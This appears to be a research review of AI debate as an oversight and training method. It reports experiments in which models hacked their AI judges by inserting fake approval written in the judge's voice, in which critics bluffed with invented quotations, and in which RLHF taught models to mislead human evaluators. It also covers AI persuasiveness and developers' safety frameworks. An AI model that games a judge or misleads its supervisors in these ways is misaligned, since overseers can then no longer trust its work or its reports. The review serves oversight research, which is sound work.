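| Generator's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The generator's reward rises by a third, although it solves no more problems than before. The judge's accuracy still looks respectable, but a judge that accepted every solution would be right 70 per cent of the time. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) shows that the judge's verdicts now contain little information about which solutions are correct. The MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions.

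In the actual RLAIF runs the MCC fell steadily, while in the debate runs it held up for much longer. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this also explains debate's higher peak, because the model could learn mathematics for longer before persuasion became the easier way to earn reward, but they don't claim to understand the mechanism.

Slower learning may explain some of the delay. The learning rate was cut to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator, so the generator would also take longer to discover how to fool the judge. It is less clear that slower learning explains the higher peak.

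Another of their experiments suggests that hacking spreads easily to new problems. They trained the model on only a fifth of the problems and compared its rewards on those with its rewards on new ones. The model did much worse on new problems when trained with the answer key, but the difference was small when it was trained with the judge. They conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more readily than learning mathematics does. Their intuitive explanation is that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool and then use it everywhere.

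Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the model learned to hack the judge faster than in ordinary RLAIF. When the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell more sharply.

### The tactics the models learned

In the RLAIF runs, the model learned to insert passages into its solutions that declared them correct, written in the voice of the judge or of a critic who took no part. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such passages when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's own written assessment shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

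In one published example, a boss puts nine numbered letters, one at a time and in order, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time, and letter 8 is done by lunch. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The model answered 128, the number of ways in which letters 1 to 7 could be either typed or waiting, because it assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be done, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. The model's solution then continued with imaginary approval from the critic and the judge, including the words "Easy win," and the actual judge accepted the solution.

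Under debate the generator stopped doing this, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to identify steps that the generator had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority. In one example the critic pointed out that a solution relied on a value that no set of positive numbers could produce, and the judge checked this and agreed. In another it claimed that a sound solution contradicted itself, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the complaint.

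This reasonably good behaviour depended on the word limit that kept the critic from winning through verbosity. Kenton and colleagues penalised critics for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Even at 150 words, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, although the generator's accuracy held up. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

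Irving and colleagues had expected the other debater to expose this kind of manipulation. In these runs the critic spoke last, so the generator could not object. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this short version of debate than against debate in general.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, in which the critic did learn to raise spurious objections that the judge believed. This hacking got worse as training went on, although the generator became more accurate. The experiment used a similar design with a different model, Qwen3-30B, and easier mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how long it could reason. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained still had to learn both to solve the problems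 and to criticise solutions.

Accuracy can rise while judging gets worse. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), explain that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. A judge that rejects most correct solutions still trains the generator to be correct, as long as it rejects a larger share of incorrect ones. For the question of spillover, this is the worst combination in these experiments, because the model gets better at its task while the judge gets worse at telling whether a particular answer is right, an ability that oversight needs.

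Training by debate can also fail outright. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that reinforcement learning on prover-estimator debate led a model to adopt degenerate strategies. However, their model had only a billion parameters, far fewer than the models developers would want to supervise.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. It could no longer solve most problems itself, so it had to rely on what the two sides wrote. They used this judge to compare RLAIF, the usual debate, and a longer debate in which the generator replied to the critic.

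The longer debate kept the judging steadiest and produced the most accurate model. The usual debate came second and RLAIF third. With the extra reply, the generator trained by the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained by the normal judge in a two-turn debate. With the normal judge, the extra reply made no difference. Supporters of debate would hope for this pattern, because it suggests that more debate can partly make up for a weaker supervisor.

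The transcripts are less encouraging. The critic mainly tried to bluff the weakened judge. It fabricated quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, using capital letters for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were usually about copying mistakes. The bluffs easily swayed the judge in the usual debate. In the longer one, the generator responded with bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. The judge also paid more attention to the mathematics there, and the generator's first solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra rounds, but they had hoped for better behaviour from both sides.

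The generator and the critic share weights, so a model released after such training would have practised bluffing as well as mathematics. Testing its accuracy on new problems doesn't show whether the bluffing carries over to conversations outside the game.

### Instructions against incentives

The critic learned to bluff even though its standard instructions were to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and attacking only errors that affected the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because its reward depended on the judge deciding against the generator. It behaved the same way when instructed instead to present the strongest evidence against the solution.

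Rewards also overrode bad instructions. In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily, and one solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started much lower than usual but rose to about the usual peak as the model learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The researchers think this was the easier way to win.

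The generator also recovered under RLAIF, so recovery does not require an opponent. Debate again led to a higher peak and steadier judging. When the researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the generator still became about as accurate as in an ordinary debate, but the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept accepting them as real.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model can drop a goal added by a prompt as soon as that goal stops being rewarded, whereas a goal acquired during training may be harder to remove. Still, the runs suggest that developers can't get honest debate by asking for it, because training tends to remove honesty when it loses a debater votes.

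### Do debaters learn better arguments?

The earlier evidence is more favourable to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to find that training debaters by self-play made the judge more accurate. The AI company Anthropic had also trained debaters by self-play in 2023, with a judge trained extensively on questions with known answers, but the judge did not become significantly more accurate.

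The debaters were copies of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long texts. Both debaters could read the whole story, and one was assigned the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one. The judge could read only the passages of it that the debaters quoted. The debaters first learned to imitate existing debates, then improved by arguing against themselves. At each turn a debater produced two alternative speeches, and training made it more likely to give the one that led to a more favourable verdict.

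Arnesen and colleagues found that training made debaters more persuasive. The version that had only learned by imitation won 31 per cent of its debates against other versions, and the fully trained one won 67 per cent. The judge also became four percentage points more accurate, although nobody rewarded the debaters for its accuracy or trained it on their speeches. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

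The two kinds of training also produced different habits. By the end, debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70 per cent fewer, although that trend was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in their second speech repeated ones from the first. The debaters' methods also worked on a different judge. Across versions of the model, debaters' win rates before the original judge and before an untrained GPT-4o correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently learned more about the original judge's quirks.

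These results are evidence about persuasion and oversight, but not about whether debate makes a model better at its task. The debaters could see the text and were assigned their answers, so the experiment didn't test whether they improved at reading comprehension. The judge's gain was also small, and it came from a setting that suits debate because the judge would notice a fake quotation. The DeepMind runs show that critics can fabricate quotations when the judge is too weak to check them.

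### Does the critic need training?

For debate training to have an effect of its own, it should matter that the opponent learns as well. The experiments disagree about this. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with setups in which the judge heard two consultants who argued for opposite answers and never saw each other's speeches:

| What the judge heard | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
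| Two consultants, with the judge's separate scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounted for seven points of the nine-point gap between debate and a single consultant. Replying to the opponent could account for at most the other two, and the judge did just as well after single-round debates, in which nobody could reply. Refutation, the mechanism Irving and colleagues relied on, apparently contributed little.

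Arcadia Alignment studied the effects of debate training without changing any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model judged the results. Selecting the highest-scoring solution from a small sample imitates a generator trained to score well with the judge. Selecting the critique that lowers the score most imitates a trained critic.

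The main experiment covered 28 questions in programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles. Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate on programming, which is reward hacking, but raised accuracy by 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic that hadn't been selected for strength reduced the hacking on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but made results worse on proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate also beat a generator that had as many words to think with, so these gains weren't simply a result of longer texts. On proofs, the extra thinking worked better than debate.

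By contrast, choosing the strongest critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. Arcadia Alignment don't rule out a small benefit, because their estimates become noisier as selection gets stricter.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic worked no better than RLAIF, and sometimes worse, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the generator. Both results could be right, because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions applies only mild optimization pressure compared with a full training run. Arcadia Alignment themselves suggest that a generator under stronger pressure might learn to exploit a fixed critic.

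How much difference debate research makes depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If an ordinary critic is enough, a developer could get most of the gain by adding one prompt to an RLAIF run, without help from debate researchers. If the critic has to learn too, developers would need to know how to keep the game balanced, which they can learn from debate research. The research would then have a larger effect on both capability and oversight.

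A trained critic may also be limited by its judge. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned well when rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. It could often identify the right verdict and still fail to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

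A critique can persuade the judge and still contain an error. Arcadia Alignment give an example in which the generator offers a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critique left the judge slightly in favour of the formula. A strong one brought the formula's score down to zero by testing it on a network with two branches of one step each. The formula gives 6 and the critique gives 4, but the correct answer is 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four more on average. The critique was right that the formula fails, but it miscalculated the correct answer, and the judge sided with it anyway. Arcadia Alignment's wider concern is that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate.

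### What a capabilities team would gain

For tasks with an answer key, these experiments give a capabilities team little reason to use debate. RLVR made the model 2.6 points more accurate at its peak and needed no critic. Debate needs more training steps, and the two roles may interfere with each other's learning because they share weights. Giving each role its own weights would avoid that but double the memory needed. Debate also makes the software more complicated and the training harder to run. Accuracy fell more between familiar and new problems with RLVR than with debate, but RLVR was still more accurate on the new ones.

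Most of the capability gains from debate would therefore have to come from hard-to-check tasks, where models have plenty of room to improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that models' progress in areas such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments lags behind their progress in mathematics and programming, and that developers still rely on experts' labels or other models' ratings.

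On such tasks, debate and RLAIF should be compared at the end of training. By then, RLAIF in the DeepMind runs had produced a less accurate model that routinely impersonated its judge. If debate prevented the same decline in a task such as research planning, developers would get a model that was both more useful and less deceptive. The capability and alignment gains would both come from a reward that continued to track the quality of the work.

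Critics can point out that the evidence for the alignment gain is still limited. Kenton and colleagues found better verdicts and fewer tricks in mathematical solutions, but they left scheming, sycophancy and deception to future work.

They consider the most critical open question to be whether any of this carries over to tasks without verifiable answers. They expect a judge will find it harder to distinguish persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones when there is no definite fact to settle the matter. But mathematics also put debate at a disadvantage, because the verdict depended only on the final answer. A judge that had found a flaw in the reasoning might still have to solve the problem itself to see whether the answer was wrong. On a task where the reasoning itself counts, finding the flaw could be enough.

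It may be hard to tell whether training by debate has worked. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) did not use debate, but trained models against AI judges on tasks without verifiable answers and had a stronger AI judge assess the results. Models trained with judges that reasoned before deciding scored very well with the stronger judge by learning to write adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with an AI judge. If a debate-trained model did well in such an assessment, the score alone wouldn't show whether it had become more capable, better aligned or only more convincing.

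## Does debate research make AI more persuasive in general?

An AI system that learns to win debates may also become better at convincing people in ordinary conversation. The debate experiments so far can't confirm this or rule it out. Arnesen et al. and Kenton et al. measured how well their models convinced AI judges in debates, but neither group then had the models talk to people about unrelated topics. Indirect evidence suggests that debate training could make a model more persuasive, but it also shows that developers' ordinary models already persuade people better than human experts do when given only a suitable prompt.

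### From the judge to the public

Debate training reinforces whatever persuades the judge, which in the DeepMind runs included wordiness, emphatic language and invented quotations. If these also persuade people in general, the training has made the model more persuasive outside debate. When the developer then releases the model as an assistant, it talks to users with no opponent to object.

The most doubtful part of this argument is probably the assumption that skill at persuading AI judges carries over to persuading people. An AI judge may have quirks that no human shares, and tricks that rely on them would be useless outside training. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters did about as well with a second AI judge as with the first, which suggests that they had learned more than how to exploit the quirks of one judge. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing a judge carried over to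 new problems more readily than skill at mathematics. However, both results concern AI judges and a single kind of task, and going from one mathematics problem to another is a much smaller change than going from mathematics to a conversation about immigration.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a recorded talk, an audience member asked whether rewarding good debaters also rewards manipulation. The speaker called this a common worry and replied that we have to rely on the other debater to point out lies, and that the judge could also refuse to accept arguments from a debater who breaks agreed rules of good faith. Irving and colleagues gave essentially the same reply in 2018, without the rules. It explains why manipulation might not be rewarded during training, but a user who talks to the model alone has no opposing debater to point out lies and no agreed rules to hold the model to.

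A supporter of debate could answer that the model's habits carry over to other settings. If misleading claims kept losing debates, the model may have stopped making them, which would make it more honest without an opponent too. But it could also learn to behave differently when no opponent will reply. The protocol may affect which of these it learns. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the sides, so in every debate one copy of the model practised defending a wrong answer. In the DeepMind version, the generator defends its own solution and has no reason to prefer a wrong one, although the critic often practises attacking correct ones.

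### More persuasive debaters and more accurate judges

Some evidence supports the reply within the debate game. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used much the same set-up as Arnesen and colleagues did later, in which the debaters could read a QuALITY story but the judge couldn't. The debates ran for three rounds, with speeches of at most 150 words, and a program marked each quotation that matched the story exactly.

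To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 32 versions of each speech. GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story any more than the judge could, then picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Some debaters also revised their drafts using another model's criticism, but this helped less.

The researchers rated 20 debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings, E₁ and E₂, predicts how often each side wins:

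chance that debater 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) ÷ 400))

A 100-point rating lead means winning 64 per cent of the time. Each debater received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were generally more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive models.

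As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76 per cent of the time with strongly optimised debaters, 54 per cent with a single consultant and 48 per cent without help. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with a consultant and 60 per cent without help.

In consultancy, however, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate, because choosing the most convincing speeches helped consultants more when they were wrong than when they were right. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room for improvement at arguing for false ones.

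An assistant that talks to a user is in the consultant's position, so this result is more relevant to the worry than the success of debate. But it may be exaggerated, because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Arnesen and colleagues used a better calibrated judge and found a milder failure, in which training consultants did not improve accuracy.

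Debaters can also get better at defending wrong answers even as the right answer's advantage grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak debater has a rating of 20 when defending right answers and 0 when defending wrong ones, while a strong debater has ratings of 250 and 100. When two copies of the weak debater meet, the right answer wins 53 per cent of the time. With two copies of the strong debater, it wins 70 per cent of the time. But if the strong debater defends a wrong answer against the weak one, the wrong answer wins 61 per cent of the time. Stronger debaters help the judge as long as both sides are equally strong, but a user arguing with an AI system usually isn't as strong a debater as the system.

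### How much depended on the hidden story

Much of the right answer's advantage came from the quotations. The judge couldn't read the story, so the marked quotations were the only statements it could safely trust. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story that supported it, and the judge became less accurate. When they removed the arguments and left only the quotations, the judge became more accurate than when it had both, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side on balance.

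Khan and colleagues didn't test debates before judges who could read the story. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5 per cent of the time when it had the text, so debaters could have added little. The researchers expect useful forms of debate to need evidence that a judge can verify, such as quotations from trusted sources or experimental data. Most conversations with an AI assistant include no such check, so a model that has learned to support every point with a quotation would sound well informed whether or not the quotations were real.

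We can't tell from these debaters whether the skill lasts, because picking the best of several drafts doesn't change the model. Once the selection stopped, the models were as persuasive as before. A lasting effect would require changing the model's weights, as Arnesen and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues did.

### Does RLHF already teach models to mislead?

RLHF also rewards a model for convincing evaluators, but without an opponent to challenge it. If RLHF already makes models misleading, replacing some of it with debate might even help. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF does this, using two models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for each answer, and the other wrote programs. People then had three minutes to check an answer against the passage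 or ten minutes to test a program.

After the models were trained with RLHF, people's approval of their work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. People also became worse at spotting errors. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with a reward model made for the question-answering task, and from 47 to 70 per cent with one based on general preferences. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The question-answering model had learned to invent convincing statistics and to defend wrong answers without contradicting itself. The faulty programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that people wrote for them.

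The models trained on automatic substitutes for human judgement, not on the verdicts of these particular people, yet the models still misled them. That looks like the kind of transfer that would have to happen for the worry about debate to be justified.

But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the question-answering half of the experiment. They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that, in 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no story at all. Because the model usually lacked the information it needed and the reward model couldn't check its answers, training could teach it little except how to sound right.

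They then repeated the set-up with general preferences, using a newer model that could reason before answering and giving the full text to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward went up. With the newer model but without the full text, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people. The programming half of the original experiment had a milder version of the same fault, because the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the size of the effect. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF already causes most of the harm that critics fear from debate.

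Data that debate researchers collect to study oversight can also end up training models to persuade, even if nobody trains a debater. This happened when Wen and colleagues built their task-specific reward model from human judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected. When the critics asked why the reward model had no access to the story, the paper's first author replied that the human judges in the earlier work couldn't see it either. But those judges could rely on marked quotations, and in a debate they also heard an opponent. Without these aids, a judge who can't see the evidence mostly rewards whatever sounds plausible.

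### How persuasive are ordinary models?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI models with people who had strong reasons to do well in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The research covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were prompted to persuade by providing information.

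The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for the random laypeople, who could earn only £10 extra. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
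|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over coached debaters comes from a comparison within one study, and its other leads come from pooled data. Coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

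In the fourth study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers asked participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

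AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

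### What persuasion training adds

In an earlier set of experiments, researchers deliberately trained AI to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. They trained a reward model on about 56,000 previous conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Khan and colleagues had improved their debaters in much the same way, but this reward model was trained on actual changes of opinion.

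| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Asking for facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |

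On commercial models, the reward model added only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar to offer much choice. Tailoring arguments to the individual added about 0.4 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points. That is less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably about the same size and differed mainly in how OpenAI trained them after the initial training.

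Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. In the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but didn't convince more people. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to make many claims runs out of good ones.

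Debate might be an exception to this pattern. If the opponent exposes false claims and the judge can check them, debate could train a model to persuade with less loss of accuracy. The DeepMind critic's invented quotations show that this might not happen when the judge is weak.

### How much could debate training add?

Someone who wants a persuasive model has little need for debate research, because they can directly reward a model for changing people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with a reward model and raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Debate is a less direct method, since it rewards winning an argument about a factual question against an opponent. Debate research therefore probably adds little to deliberate misuse.

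An unintended increase in a general-purpose assistant's persuasiveness is harder to estimate. The 0.6-point gain on commercial models suggests that further optimisation for persuasion may add little. But choosing among 12 or 20 replies is only mild optimisation, as in Arcadia Alignment's experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues think a reward model could achieve more if it chose among replies to different prompts. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that training after the initial stage can change persuasiveness substantially. A large effect from debate is possible, but there is no experimental evidence of one.

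Whether debate training makes models more persuasive in general may depend largely on word limits. If models persuade people mainly by making many claims, a debater limited to 150 words gets no practice at the most effective method. Khan and colleagues imposed their limit because AI judges favored longer arguments regardless of quality, and Kenton and colleagues had a similar reason. Developers who dropped these limits to allow more thorough debates would reward the long, fact-filled messages that also persuade the public. However, limits could teach a debater to fit more claims into fewer words, which might make it more persuasive once the limits are gone.

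In people, skill at formal debate seems to carry over only modestly to changing strangers' minds. The elite debaters in the 2026 study had competed for almost nine years on average, yet they moved opinions only 3.6 points further than random members of the public and 1.1 points further than the best performers in the persuasion tournament. Some of that difference may come from their preparation, larger prizes or natural talent rather than their debating experience. This is a loose comparison, since AI systems may generalise differently.

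Even though models are already so persuasive on political issues, debate training could still be a problem for alignment if it makes them noticeably better at getting faulty work past their supervisors. The participants in these studies were ordinary people discussing policies on which they could reasonably disagree. An AI supervisor or a human expert who checks a safety argument has a different task, with right and wrong answers and usually more time. Debate trains models on something much closer to that task, so it could help them mislead supervisors even if it adds little to their power over voters.

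### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

Whether anyone would notice such an increase depends partly on what developers test for. Large AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's first version, a beta, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only three, and persuasion isn't among them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company will deal with persuasion in other ways, including its written rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

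Those measures cover how people use a model and how it should behave, but they don't require OpenAI to measure whether a new training method has made the model more persuasive. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected strongly to the change. It noted that similar frameworks at other companies, which at that time would have included Anthropic's, also lacked a persuasion category. An analyst at the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators.

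Later that year, Google DeepMind moved in the other direction and announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still includes the level and lists it under misuse, so it is aimed mainly at people who would use a model to manipulate others, rather than at a model that misleads its own supervisors. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, adds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited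 external accountability.

Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation level exploratory and describes how it tests for manipulation with human participants. Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to get material without AI, talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or talk to a model without such instructions. Afterwards they measure both attitudes and behaviour. Google DeepMind already has both this test and debate-trained models. Running the test on a model before and after debate training, with topics that never came up in the debates, would show directly whether the skill carries over.

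## How much does debate help people and weaker models oversee stronger ones?

In most experiments, judges who hear a debate are right more often than judges who hear a single consultant. It is less certain that debate makes judges more accurate than they would be alone. The gain seems to depend on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't, and on how the judge uses their arguments.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

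The earliest experiments with people found no clear benefit. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions from QuALITY in front of human judges, first with one turn of argument and then with two. Neither version made the judges significantly more accurate.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result from longer debates. Nineteen people, including twelve members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Only the debaters could read the science fiction story they were arguing about. The judge could question both sides and decide when to stop, but lost points for every extra round. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

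The opponent helped mostly by making evidence harder to hide. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Among debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked a useful passage in 46 per cent, and the judge had stopped after a single round in 25 per cent. Michael and colleagues think that better debaters and stricter rules could prevent such mistakes, but admit that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters never discovered.

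When GPT-4 was the debater and consultant, the advantage disappeared. Human judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and was bad at lying. When it argued for a wrong answer as a consultant, judges rejected that answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for human consultants. Debate may therefore add little until AI systems deceive well enough that judges need an opponent's help.

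As in the digit experiment, the debaters knew more than the judge only because they could see more. Two people competing to quote the most useful passages can inform such a judge well, and the setup resembles some real uses of AI, since nobody can read everything a model has read. But an experiment with a hidden text provides little evidence about whether debate would help a supervisor who has all the facts and still can't follow the model's reasoning.

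In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro debated nine sets of questions before AI judges that were equally capable or weaker. In three of the sets, the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters had read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge and debaters had the same information.

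Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions. It clearly helped more than letting the judge answer alone only when the judge couldn't see the article the questions were about, and even then it did no better than giving the judge the article. On the other questions, judges that were weaker than the debaters, but not too weak, gained little or nothing from debate.

Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. In another version of their 2024 experiment, the AI chose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge as easily of wrong choices as of correct ones. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly worse at accepting correct choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones. This matters for training because a judge that approves whatever the model already believes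 would reinforce the model's mistakes.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines the harder case, in which nothing is hidden from the judge. A model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, played by the same model, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither debater had to defend a position it considered false. This setup was compared with one in which the model argued for its solution without a critic.

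The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which penalises a judge for giving the same verdict every time. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated:

F1 = 2 × right uses ÷ (2 × right uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". If a judge accepts all of 100 solutions and 70 are right, its accuracy is 70 per cent. But its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

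The last column of the table below gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked something out for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
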